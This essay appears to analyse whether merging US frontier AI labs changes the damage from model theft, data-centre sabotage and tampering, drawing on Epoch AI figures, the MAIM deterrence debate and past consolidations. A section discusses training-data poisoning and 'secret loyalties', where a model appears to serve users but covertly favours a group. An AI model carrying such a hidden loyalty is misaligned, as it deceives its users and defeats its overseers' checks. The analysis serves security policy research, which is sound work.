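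A stolen method benefits a rival only until he would have found it himself, which may not take long. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. In both cases, the imitators knew from a public release that it was possible. Rivals don't have that knowledge when a lab uses a method without disclosing it, so stealing the method might save them much more time.

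A thief who learns a method still has to train a model that uses it. Epoch AI allows about three months for a new training run, during which the leading labs make further progress.

Above all, the thief would still lack computing power. The United States has 16 times as much computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. Epoch AI doubts that a lab with a tenth of its rivals' computing power can fully make up the difference, even by combining invention, copying and training on their models' answers. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so China could still use stolen weights for a few priorities such as hacking or weapons research. It would probably have to run them at home, because although Chinese companies rent many advanced chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, running a stolen American model there would risk discovery.

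A shortage of chips also makes some secrets more valuable. According to Epoch AI, most of the computing power that AI labs buy goes to experiments, and even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can copy much of what others discover, spend more on experiments than on their final training runs. A thief with a lab's full experimental records would know which ideas had failed and could save chips by not trying them. For a thief in China's position, those records might be worth more than the weights.

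### How alike the labs are

The damage from a theft at one of several labs depends on how far that lab is behind the best. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the top position on its index between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, at 98 days, whereas GPT-4 had led for 352 days before the period began.

The count slightly overstates how often the lead passed between companies. At least two of the changes were OpenAI replacing its own model, and some were smaller than the index's margin of error. Still, a lab that takes the top position seven weeks after a rival was probably never far behind. One reason is that secrets spread as researchers change employers, talk to each other and work out from public information what a competitor must have done.

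In June 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 points, Anthropic's 161.0, Google DeepMind's 155.1 and the best Chinese model 153.2. At 14 points a year, Anthropic was about a week behind OpenAI. Google was more than five months behind, and less than two months ahead of China. A spy who copied Anthropic's model that month would have been practically at the frontier, but copying Google's would have gained them rather little.

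The index covers only released models, and its margins of error are several points wide, so Google may well have held something better internally. The order also changes: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index in spring 2025. At any given time, a thief would therefore gain nearly as much from stealing from the second lab as from the first, though this may not be true of labs further down.

### The months lost in a single theft

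This estimate uses a lead of 6.5 months and assumes that the labs are evenly spaced, each 1.6 months behind the one ahead. The 1.6 months is the median stay of seven weeks, converted to months. If a thief steals from the runner-up, the leader is still 1.6 months ahead of him, so the theft shortens the lead by 6.5 − 1.6 = 4.9 months. A merged project has no other lab ahead of it, so a theft there eliminates the whole lead.

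| What the thief robs | Lead before | Lead left | Months lost | Compared with the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The runner-up among several labs | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1 |
| A merged project with the same lead | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| A merged project with a longer lead | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2.4 |

A theft from the second-place lab is a reasonable proxy for a theft from a lab chosen at random. With three evenly spaced labs, a theft from the first, second or third would cost 6.5, 4.9 or 3.3 months, an average of 4.9.

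The first ratio depends on the length of the lead. If China is only 4 months behind, a theft from the runner-up shortens the lead by 2.4 months and a theft from an equally advanced merged project shortens it by 4, a ratio of about 1.7. With a 10-month lead, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Separate labs therefore reduce the damage by a larger proportion when the lead is shorter.

It is much less certain that a merger would stretch the lead to 12 months. If three labs with equal numbers of chips pooled them, the lead would grow by about five months, to nearly 12, under the rule of 3.25 months per doubling. A project that also stopped selling access might reach 12 months by shutting out distillers, since the lag expected from computing power alone is 13 months. Either way, the project would have to run at least as well as the labs did, which many of Forethought's commenters doubted.

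The ratios are larger if we count how long the loss lasts. A six-month advantage from stolen weights takes six months to fade, so the total benefit grows with the square of the months stolen. A theft from the merged project then does 1.8 times as much harm as one from the runner-up if the lead is unchanged, and 6 times as much if the lead is 12 months. These figures apply to a single theft of weights. If a spy keeps copying each new model, the advantage does not fade, so the simple ratios of 1.3 and 2.4 apply instead.

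### Why the loss from a merged project need not be larger

A capable state would choose its target deliberately. If it can get into the leading lab, the theft takes 6.5 months of lead whether the labs are separate or merged into a project with the same lead, so the ratio of the two losses is 1. Stealing from the runner-up would still take about three-quarters as much. Advocates of merging can reasonably argue that the country could already lose most of its lead in one theft, and that separate labs give a thief several places to attempt it.

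The 12-month loss looks worse than it is, because 5.5 of those months of lead would not have existed without the merger. After a theft, the merged project has no lead and the separate labs have a lead of 1.6 months. That difference matters, but it is much smaller than the 7.1-month difference between the two losses.

On the other hand, a government that expected a 12-month lead might have planned to spend part of it on safety testing, and would lose that time. The thief would also have a more capable model than he could have stolen from any separate lab on that date, which matters for hacking or weapons regardless of who is ahead in the race. Shah's rule of comparing arrangements at equal capability removes some of this capability difference, since the labs would reach the same level later.

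Merging might also bring together methods that only one lab knew. If three labs each had a different method worth 3.25 months, robbing the merged project would give a thief all three instead of one. Labs copy each other quickly, which suggests that few methods stay exclusive for long, but outsiders cannot check this because they don't know about the methods that are still secret.

### Spread to criminals and other groups

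The benefit of a theft to criminals can be measured by how much sooner it gives them a model they could soon have downloaded for free. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. Its average gap of 8 points would take nearly seven months to close at the usual pace, so the estimate depends partly on whether one uses actual release dates or a trend line. In an earlier analysis, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber attacks.

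Free models can already do some damage. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, the free model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it. The testers concluded that, once given access to a network, it could attack small and poorly defended companies on its own, though the simulation had no active defenders. The extra harm from a theft is roughly what the leading models' greater skill would make possible in the months before free models catch up.

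Early access can still matter a lot if the stolen model is the first that can help make something like a biological weapon. The damage also depends on how many people get the model. A state has strong reasons to keep stolen weights to itself, but a gang may sell or publish them, and then the rival state has them as well. A public leak therefore ends the country's lead and also gives criminals the model.

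The four-to-seven-month limit also depends on Chinese companies still publishing their models, and Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. A merged project with a 12-month lead would also weaken the limit, because the best free models are mostly Chinese and would be further behind. The project's better defences might keep the gangs out, but a gang that got in would have a bigger head start.

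### What limits the loss

Suppose a project uses compartmentation to keep two unrelated methods, worth 3.25 months each, in separate groups with no staff in common. If one spy steals a method, the project loses 3.25 months instead of 6.5. The earlier contest example assumed that half the secrets would be worthless without the other half. Methods probably keep some value on their own, so separating them reduces the damage from a theft but still leaves the thief with something useful.

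The burden falls mainly on staff and hiring. AI Frontiers notes that a standard government background check can take months or even years, and that by some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers came from China, so a project might be unable to clear many of the people it wants to hire. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers sent to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Closing the other frontier labs would remove some of their alternatives, but they could still join start-ups. Nevo, the RAND researcher, thinks the burden would be narrower than critics fear, because most lab work needs no direct access to the full weights and only small groups would have to work in isolation. But he was talking about protecting weights, and many more people need to know the methods.

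Keeping fewer copies of the weights mostly makes theft less likely. It limits the loss only if the easiest copies to reach are of an older model. A project that sold a model three months behind its best, and kept the best offline, would lose 3.5 months instead of 6.5 to a thief who broke into the servers that customers use. The project would earn less revenue, and customers would wait three months for every improvement. A lab with rivals would also lose customers to whichever competitor released first, so separate labs would need a rule that bound them all. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked tamper-proof hardware modules for weights among their ten most important priorities, but somebody still has to design and build them.

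Early detection can stop a thief from taking the next model, though it cannot recover one already stolen. With a 6.5-month lead, a single theft of weights shortens the lead by an average of only about 0.9 months over the following two years, because the stolen model becomes outdated. On the same measure, a spy who copies each new model for six months before being caught shortens the lead by 2.5 months, and one who is never caught eliminates all 6.5. So for a merged project, finding a spy quickly may be worth more than making it slightly harder for him to get in.

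Detecting theft requires monitoring staff. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden's leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could be threats. It began to require two people to approve sensitive tasks, monitored employees for unusual behaviour and ran independent audits. Researchers used to moving quickly would find all three restrictive. Labs can also warn each other about incidents, though this means telling competitors about their own breaches. The experts ranked sharing this information second among their priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

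The last safeguard is a rival lab that the thief has not robbed, which leaves 1.6 months of lead in the example. Keeping several labs means paying for the same research more than once and dividing the chips. If a merger really could stretch the lead to 12 months, the country would give up 5.5 months of lead by keeping the labs separate, in order to have 1.6 left after a theft. It would lose those 1.6 months too if the thief had also robbed the leader, perhaps through a cloud host that both labs used.

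## Estimating the damage from sabotage and tampering

The estimate of the harm from theft assumed that the owner kept the model and the machines needed to improve it. A saboteur may destroy either, or alter the model so that its owner can no longer trust it. The harm then depends on how long the damage lasts and what else the country can use in the meantime. Some precautions that limit this harm also make theft easier.

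### Spare copies and spare labs

A thief needs to reach only one copy of the weights, whereas a saboteur who wants to destroy the model has to reach every copy. Suppose that in a year each copy has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen and a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed, and that what happens to one copy doesn't affect the others.

| Copies | Chance that thieves get at least one | Chance that saboteurs destroy all |
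|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 40.1% | Practically zero |

The second copy removes nearly all the risk of losing the model, and further copies mostly make theft easier. A second copy probably adds less theft risk than the table suggests, because an offline backup is harder to steal than a copy that serves customers. Harris and Harris also think it is relatively easy to preserve weights through an attack on a data centre.

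Spare labs involve the same trade-off on a larger scale, since each gives thieves another target but lets work continue if another lab is sabotaged. Chips and buildings are much harder to replace than weights, so most of the damage from sabotage would come from losing them.

### How cheaply an attacker could disable a data centre

In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data centre that housed AI clusters for a large cloud company, with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator judged that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. Asked how long it would take to get running again, the site's head of security said, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris say an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could put the $2 billion facility out of action for over six months. They estimate that preventing this would cost a few hundred thousand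 dollars, and they left the attack method out of the published study.

Repairs would be slow because many critical components are on back-order for years. Chinese manufacturers dominate the supply of some of them, and most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts. China could therefore prolong an outage by shipping replacements late. Harris and Harris expect such delays to look like ordinary supply problems. They found that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of the small chips that monitor and manage servers. An attacker who compromised that company's products could reach many labs' machines at once.

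The study draws on more than 100 interviews, but the cost and repair figures come from one tour and the judgement of a few people. Nobody carried out the attack, and outsiders can't check how it would work because of redactions. The finding is good evidence that experienced saboteurs can spot weaknesses that data-centre companies have missed, but much weaker evidence about how a typical site would fare.

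A real attack partly supports the repair estimate. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the outages affected banking and payments. At the end of April Amazon still expected restoration to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). The attack shows that repairs can take months even for one of the richest companies, but these were military strikes during a war, so they don't show that a cheap, covert attack would work.

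RAND's security levels did not help with this estimate because they concern theft of weights. A lab could in principle meet a high level and still be easy to shut down.

### Theft followed by sabotage

Some security specialists, including former NSA officers, told Harris and Harris that the most likely outcome on the present course is that China copies an American lab's work, then disrupts the lab while Chinese companies finish. This scenario combines theft with sabotage. It is a forecast by people whose job is to imagine such operations, and no public case has followed the whole sequence.

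Sabotage can also make theft easier. If an attack closes a project's most secure data centre, its managers have to stop work or move to a site that was not built to keep out state spies. Harris and Harris conclude that a project in a race cannot protect its weights without also protecting its buildings from destruction. The choice between stopping and moving would be hardest for a merged project that had spent everything on one secure site. A second site built to the same standard would solve the problem, at considerable cost. The choice is easier if neither state is racing and each only wants to stop the other, because the project can then keep its weights secured while it waits for repairs.

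### One organisation can have many sites

The number of organisations and the number of sites they use are separate choices. One project could train models at five sites on different power grids, while five competing labs could rent space in the same region. The table uses the 6.5-month lead from the theft estimate, with labs 1.6 months apart, and an assumed six-month closure of the sites affected by an attack.

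| Arrangement | Lead left after sabotage | Lead left if the attacker first stole the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One project, one site | 0.5 months | 6 months behind |
| One project, five equal sites, one closed | 5.3 months | 1.2 months behind |
| Five labs, the leader's only site closed | 4.9 months | 1.6 months behind |
| Five labs, all their sites closed together | 0.5 months | 6 months behind |

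The one-site project makes no progress for six months while its rival advances. The five-site project loses a fifth of its chips, which sets it back roughly 1.2 months if the other sites can take over the work. If the leading lab of five stops, the runner-up is only 1.6 months behind it. The figures in the right-hand column are based on the assumption that the thief can then advance as fast as the American labs did. The thief's shortage of chips makes that unlikely, so the figures are probably too high for how far behind the country would fall.

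In this example, spreading the work over several sites protects the lead about equally well under one organisation or five, unless one event closes every site. In the Emirates, the strikes disabled two of the three Amazon sites that were supposed to back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that cloud companies design such groups of nearby sites to survive a local failure such as a fire or a power cut, so customers' standard recovery plans failed when two sites were lost at once. Separate labs that relied on that region would have lost service at the same time.

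If an attack really costs $30,000 per site, an attacker could also afford to hit all five for $150,000. But he would need more people in more places, and five simultaneous failures would be hard to pass off as accidents. Harris and Harris want security good enough to identify an attacker, because a state that expects to be identified has to fear retaliation. They also recommend building in remote parts of the country, where outsiders are easier to notice and an attack would hurt fewer bystanders.

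A project with several sites needs more copies of its weights, as well as data lines between the sites. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that states can get into even private fibre lines. Spreading the project across sites therefore loses some of the protection against theft that the merger was meant to provide.

Some failures would stop a single organisation even if its sites were far apart. An intruder who controlled its central administration system might shut down all five sites, as might a faulty software update. A budget freeze could also stop a national project, though it would not stop five private companies. Harris and Harris warn that Congress's habit of freezing budgets at the end of the fiscal year could hold up the project's money, and they recommend funding that does not expire.

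### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think it is useful for AI projects to be easy to halt. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival turn an AI lead into lasting dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage any project that came close, which would discourage everyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

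The sabotage would escalate in steps, so that the other side had chances to back down. A state might begin by covertly degrading a rival's training runs or making its chips fail more often. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. One development that Hendrycks has said should trigger a response is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors without human researchers.

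The proposal has drawn several criticisms:

- **Unclear limits.** Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI improves gradually, so no single event resembles a missile launch. A state could edge towards superintelligence without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act.
- **Poor visibility.** In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the proposal assumes.
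- **Little reason to stop.** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.
- **Escalation.** Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war.

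Hendrycks and Khoja (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025) reply that a determined state might carry on, but the threat would still make it spend money on protection and avoid the riskiest methods. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. Their reply answers the first objection better than the second, since even with a vague limit, a state needs some way of seeing when a rival is near it.

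The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to prevent the development of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage could stop a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. In the war games its author had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both kept going, more slowly, though he concedes that this is a small sample. Delay is not enough for a policy meant to prevent superintelligence, but a country trying to keep a 6.5-month lead would lose nearly all of it to a six-month delay.

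### Whether one project is easier to halt

A single project at one site would be the easiest to halt, because one successful attack would stop the country's whole effort. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a government project of that kind as easy to observe by satellite. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat.

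Several labs would be harder to stop through sabotage than one merged project. MIRI says that an attack meant to break chips works less well when the hardware varies and different organisations run it, and that defenders can limit the damage by switching machines off. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to move training elsewhere after losing a site. A merged project with many sites could do that too, but it would lose the protection of varied hardware if it standardised its equipment.

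How to judge these differences depends on whether one wants the project to be stoppable. In a reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who apparently worked on the MAIM paper says that states which prefer stability might agree to keep their computing power centralised so that it stays vulnerable. On that view, one large visible data centre is an advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend making the American AI industry more resilient. Their advice favours several sites and suppliers, whoever owns them. Mueller also co-wrote the RAND criticism of MAIM.

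The security that supporters of consolidation want would also undermine MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that mutual sabotage requires projects secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but insecure enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them. A merged project that reached SL5 would shut out rival states too. China might therefore attack before the defences were finished, which would make the contest model's early-attack problem a matter of policy. Hendrycks's side accepts this danger. The same reply suggests that a state could threaten to attack any rival that tried to build a large underground data centre.

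### Hidden changes to the model

A saboteur may prefer to leave the model working but alter its weights or training data so that it performs slightly worse, or serves him in situations its owner never tests. He might not have to break in, because he could poison training data on the internet, a method listed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Forethought also warns that merging could make a coup easier, and one way is through secret loyalties, where a model appears to serve its users but covertly favours a particular person or group.

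Restoring an earlier version of a model works only if someone notices that the model has changed. A secret loyalty need not lower any test score. Backups made after the change would also contain it, and a model that helps write its successor's code or training data might pass it on. The damage therefore grows the longer the change goes undetected, as it does with a spy who keeps copying new models.

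Forethought argues that a single project could probably install a secret loyalty more easily without being detected, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose it. Competing labs also have a commercial reason to look for faults in each other's products. However, a merged project could run better checks than any one lab. It could record every change to the weights, require two people to approve each one, and give several teams full access to look for planted behaviour. A rival lab can usually test a competitor's model only as a customer.

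An invented example shows how these might compare. Suppose a lab's own reviewers have a 30 per cent chance of finding a planted loyalty, and each of two rivals has a 10 per cent chance. The chance that somebody finds it is

*1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 43.3 per cent.*

A merged project would find it 30 per cent of the time with one such review team, and 51 per cent of the time with two teams that worked independently. The second rate is better than that of the separate labs.

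The answer changes if the project's own leaders planted the loyalty. They can choose the reviewers, limit what the reviewers see or ignore their reports, so the chance of discovery inside the project could fall close to zero. The two rival labs would still have a 19 per cent chance between them of discovering it. Forethought accepts that a single project could have formal checks on its power, but thinks they would be easier to abandon than competition, and asks what would stop a project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough. Inspectors who answered to Congress or the courts might help, but they would need access to the weights, and the president would have to let them work. A merger therefore looks like a reasonable defence against tampering by a foreign spy, but a poor one against tampering by the project's leaders.

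The number of labs also affects how far a hidden change would spread. If each of three labs with equal shares of the market has an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a tampered model, the chance that at least one does is 27.1 per cent, but the chance that all three do is 0.1 per cent. If a merged project with the same 10 per cent chance produced a tampered model, the change would reach every user. On average, a tenth of all use would involve a tampered model in both cases. But a plot that needed control of every government system at once would be a hundred times as likely to get it under the merged project. If two-thirds of the systems were enough, it would be between three and four times as likely, because the chance that at least two of the three labs are affected is 2.8 per cent. Separate labs would have a much smaller advantage if they all trained on the same poisoned web pages,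 and none if the government bought all its AI from one of them.

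## Checking the estimates against earlier consolidations

Most of the figures in the estimates so far are invented, because nobody has merged frontier labs. But governments, universities, hospitals and companies have merged other things they had to defend, and auditors or researchers have examined some of the results. None of these cases closely resembles a frontier AI project, and each is relevant to only part of the estimate.

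| Case | What the defenders merged | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Federal internet gateways | Civilian agencies' connections to the outside | How many ways in a merger can remove |
| Pentagon security stacks | Network defences at military bases | Whether fewer ways in means fewer successful attacks |
| Universities | Decisions about IT | The chance of a breach under central control |
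| Livermore and Y-12 | Stores of weapons-grade nuclear material | What defence costs, and whether the savings buy better defence |
| Hospitals and Marriott | Whole organisations | The extra risk while a merger is under way |
| Manhattan Project | Research on one weapon | The chance and cost of a theft from a single project |

### Federal internet gateways

In November 2007 the White House budget office started the Trusted Internet Connections programme, which required civilian agencies to send their outside traffic through a small number of monitored gateways. The government technology publication GCN (2008) reported that by the following summer agencies had cut their external connections from 4,300 to 2,758, and that the budget office wanted fewer than 100.

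GAO's *Information Security* (2010) gives a less favorable account. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 23 agencies, 16 of which had chosen to run their own gateways. In September 2009 those 16 said they had cut their connections from 3,286 to about 1,753 (47 per cent). They had planned to reach 1,528 by then. The budget office had approved only 32 gateways for them. In late 2008 they expected to have 46 connections left by the end of 2014, but a year later they expected to still have 140 at the end of 2015.

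Even the starting count was unreliable. When the Department of Homeland Security reviewed six agencies, one that had reported 119 connections found that it had 403. The 284 extra connections equal nearly a fifth of the total the 16 agencies said they had removed. The count was unreliable partly because the department took 17 months to define "external connection". Labs preparing to merge would face the same problem, because they can't close an entry point they haven't listed. Still, several agencies told GAO that taking the inventory had taught them a good deal about their own networks, and a security law could require separate labs to take one too.

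The programme supports Forethought's claim that consolidation removes ways in, though it took far longer than planned. Officials told GAO that fewer gateways should be easier to watch, and one agency thought its network was already more secure. But GAO's audit did not compare break-ins before and after, so we can't use the programme to estimate how much consolidation lowers P.

The agencies kept their own staff and systems, so the programme is more like separate labs under a security mandate than a merged project. Its results are discouraging for a mandate. Only three of the 16 agencies said they had put all 40 required security controls in place. In five of the six reviews, the department found that agencies had not fully implemented controls they had reported as finished. The reviewers read documents, interviewed staff and watched procedures, but they did not test whether the controls worked,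 and at one agency they looked at only one of four gateways. Forethought's worry that high standards might be hard to audit looks well founded. This is a fair argument for merging, although the same government would have to run the merged project.

Three agencies also wanted more than two gateways so that their networks would keep running in a disaster, a small example of the single-point-of-failure problem. The budget office set up a procedure for granting exceptions.

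### The Pentagon's security stacks

The Defense Department was exempt from that programme and had a more ambitious one of its own. Its Joint Regional Security Stacks are racks of firewalls, intrusion detectors and other equipment that inspect the traffic of many bases at once. The department planned to replace more than 1,000 sets of local defences with 48 regional stacks, 23 on the unclassified network and 25 on the secret one. By March 2019 it had 13 stacks working, and 144 installations had moved behind them. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation of the Joint Regional Security Stacks* (2019) therefore counts 131 fewer access points (144 minus 13).

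In a March 2018 test, an Air Force squadron that plays the enemy attacked a control system behind the stacks, and the operators did not notice. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees such tests, saw little improvement on the previous year's result. It reported another poor performance in July 2019, when the Army, Navy and Coast Guard also took part. After a bad result in February 2020, the department shut down the secret network's stacks, which no users had yet moved behind. According to DOT&E's *Joint Regional Security Stack (JRSS)*, in July 2021 the department's chief information officer decided to retire the remaining stacks within five years and move to a "zero trust" design, which checks every request for data wherever it comes from instead of relying on a guarded perimeter.

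Testers suspected that more data flowed through each stack than anyone could manage securely. In one year, the responsible agency gave its scenario-based training to 13 of the 223 Army and Air Force operators who used the equipment. The inspector general found that the agency had also left serious known flaws unrepaired. Officials expected the programme to cost $2.2 billion, but they had classed it as a "technology refresh", so they did not have to write formal requirements, a test plan or a training plan. The stacks also did not have to pass a realistic test before more bases moved behind them, and the moves continued after DOT&E had recommended stopping them.

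Neither office ran the same tests on the old local defences, so the results do not show that the bases became less safe. They do show that a count of entry points is a poor guide to P. In the earlier invented example, merging three labs cut their exposure from 450 units to 350. If the upheaval made each remaining unit about 29 per cent more likely to let an attacker in (450 / 350 ≈ 1.29), the merger would have had no security benefit. A flaw in the standard equipment would also have affected every base it protected, which is the monoculture problem again.

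This is the closest of the network cases to a national AI project, since the government ran it and expected states to attack it. The main difference is that it merged only the defences. The bases kept their own work and staff, whereas a merged AI project could in principle redesign the work to suit the defences. But that project would be under at least as much pressure to hurry. DOT&E used the stacks as an example of deployment driven by a schedule, and warned that installing unproven technology and planning to secure it later lets adversaries gain footholds that are hard to detect and remove.

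### Central control at universities

The best statistical evidence on centralisation comes from universities, some of which make IT decisions centrally while others leave them to each school or department. Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, followed 504 American institutions over four years and found that those with centralised decisions had fewer breaches. The benefit was greater at universities with more varied platforms, applications and suppliers, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2020), where two of the researchers worked.

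This fits the weakest-link account of security, in which an intruder who gets in through one careless department can reach the rest. It also suggests that central control might help more when the merging labs have very different systems than when they already work alike. But the study measures an association, which may not be causal. A university with capable managers may both centralise its IT and look after its security, and size and money could also affect both. Breach records also depend on detection. If a central office finds intrusions that a small department would miss, the true benefit would be larger than the measured one.

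*IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), an earlier version of the study, also examined universities that hired outside firms to handle their security, and corrected for the fact that these universities had chosen to outsource. After the correction, outsourcing was associated with a lower likelihood of a breach. This is relevant to consolidation because an outside security firm can serve many organisations without any of them merging.

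The study gives some support to the idea that central control lowers P, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect at AI labs. The thieves who go after student and staff records are presumably much weaker than the agencies that would attack a frontier project, and the contest model already suggested that consolidation works best against weak attackers. The study also compares ways of governing one institution, so the number of universities never changes. The equivalent for AI would be a lab moving security decisions from its research teams to one office, which any lab could do now without consolidation.

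### Fewer stores of nuclear material

The American nuclear weapons complex consolidated for reasons similar to those that supporters of a single AI project give. In January 2008 the NNSA (2008), the agency that runs the complex, complained of "too much nuclear weapons material stored at too many different sites" and was already shipping plutonium out of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It moved up the deadline for removing the rest from 2014 to 2012. The last material that needed the highest level of protection left in September 2012.

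In 2008 inspectors found weaknesses in Livermore's ability to assess its own vulnerabilities. A 2009 GAO review noted that inspectors had found the same problem in 1999, and that the lab had corrected it by 2000 but then let it return. Removing the nuclear material meant that thieves could no longer steal it from a site with a poor security record. Merging AI labs could bring the same benefit when one lab is much less secure than the others.

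The move also saved money. The NNSA's formal decision predicted savings of about $30 million a year in security costs, and later announcements put the figure at about $40 million. These are the agency's own estimates, but the principle is sound, since a site that holds even a little such material needs guards, fences and alarms. A merged AI project would likewise avoid paying for duplicate defences.

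Consolidation did not ensure that the remaining sites were well protected. Livermore's material went to five places, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Completes De-Inventorying Effort* (2014), and one of them was the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. In July 2012, two months before Livermore finished, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into Y-12. They reached the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium and stayed there singing until a single guard came to investigate 20 minutes later, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste and misconduct. Alarms had sounded, but staff were used to false alarms, and the cameras covering the area were broken. The Energy Department's Office of Inspector General, in its *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), found "troubling displays of ineptitude"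 in the response and failures to maintain critical equipment. POGO concluded from a later inspector general's report on the security upgrades that protection remained an afterthought.

Consolidation did not cause these failures. Y-12 had stored uranium for decades, and the inspector general's summary does not attribute the failures to the material from Livermore. But the case undermines the contest model's assumption that a merged project would pool the labs' budgets and turn them into stronger defences. The NNSA presented the money it saved at Livermore as a saving for taxpayers, not as extra protection for the remaining sites. And if guards at Y-12 had stopped believing the alarms, the problem there was inattention more than a lack of money. The three protesters had no inside help and would rank near the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers, yet they reached the outside wall of one of the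 most valuable buildings in the complex.

Uranium is also easier to consolidate than AI models. A thief has to carry it away, a later count will show that some is missing, and shipping it to a new site leaves none behind. None of this is true of model weights or methods. The savings on guards therefore carry over best to AI, and the reduction in risk probably carries over worst.

### The risk of the merger itself

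All of these comparisons are between the periods before and after consolidation. The transition has its own risks, and hospitals provide the best evidence about them because so many have merged and American law requires them to report breaches.

Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, combined merger records with breach reports to the Department of Health and Human Services from 2010 to 2022. Clement used a stacked difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in breaches at each group of merging hospitals with the change at hospitals outside their merger window, then pools the comparisons. Reported breaches more than doubled among the hospitals that were buying, selling or being bought. Healthcare Dive reports a 6 per cent chance of a breach in the year before and the year after a merger, against 3 per cent for hospitals that merged at other times.

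Clement thinks that combining different IT systems contributes to the increase in breaches. It can't explain all of the increase, because hacking and insider misconduct also rose before the parties had signed, when they had presumably connected few of their systems. News of a deal may attract criminals, and staff who expect to lose their jobs may grow careless or steal. Some of the increase could also come from closer scrutiny, if lawyers and accountants examining a hospital before a sale uncover breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

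The American Hospital Association's *AHA Stat Blog from AHA General Counsel Melinda Hatton* (2019) argues that mergers help protect patients' data because larger systems have more money, experts and technology for cyber security. The association's members have an interest in merging, and the post offers no measurements. But its claim is about hospitals after they merge, while Clement's result is about the transition, so both could be right. Clement also found that breaches often fell when publicly traded hospitals merged, which HIPAA Journal reports as an argument for copying how professional investors manage risk. Careful preparation may therefore remove much of the danger.

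Marriott's purchase of the Starwood hotel group shows the harm that poor preparation can do. In 2014 an unknown attacker installed a small program that let him control a Starwood device remotely. He then collected other users' logins and reached the guest reservation database. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 but made only a limited examination of its data systems, according to Clifford Chance (2020), and did not find him. He installed more malicious software after the purchase, and nobody noticed him until September 2018, when he set off an alarm on tables that held payment card details (Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott penalty notice* gives the sequence). By then he had reached an estimated 339 million guest records. The British data regulator proposed a fine of £99.2 million and eventually imposed £18.4 million.

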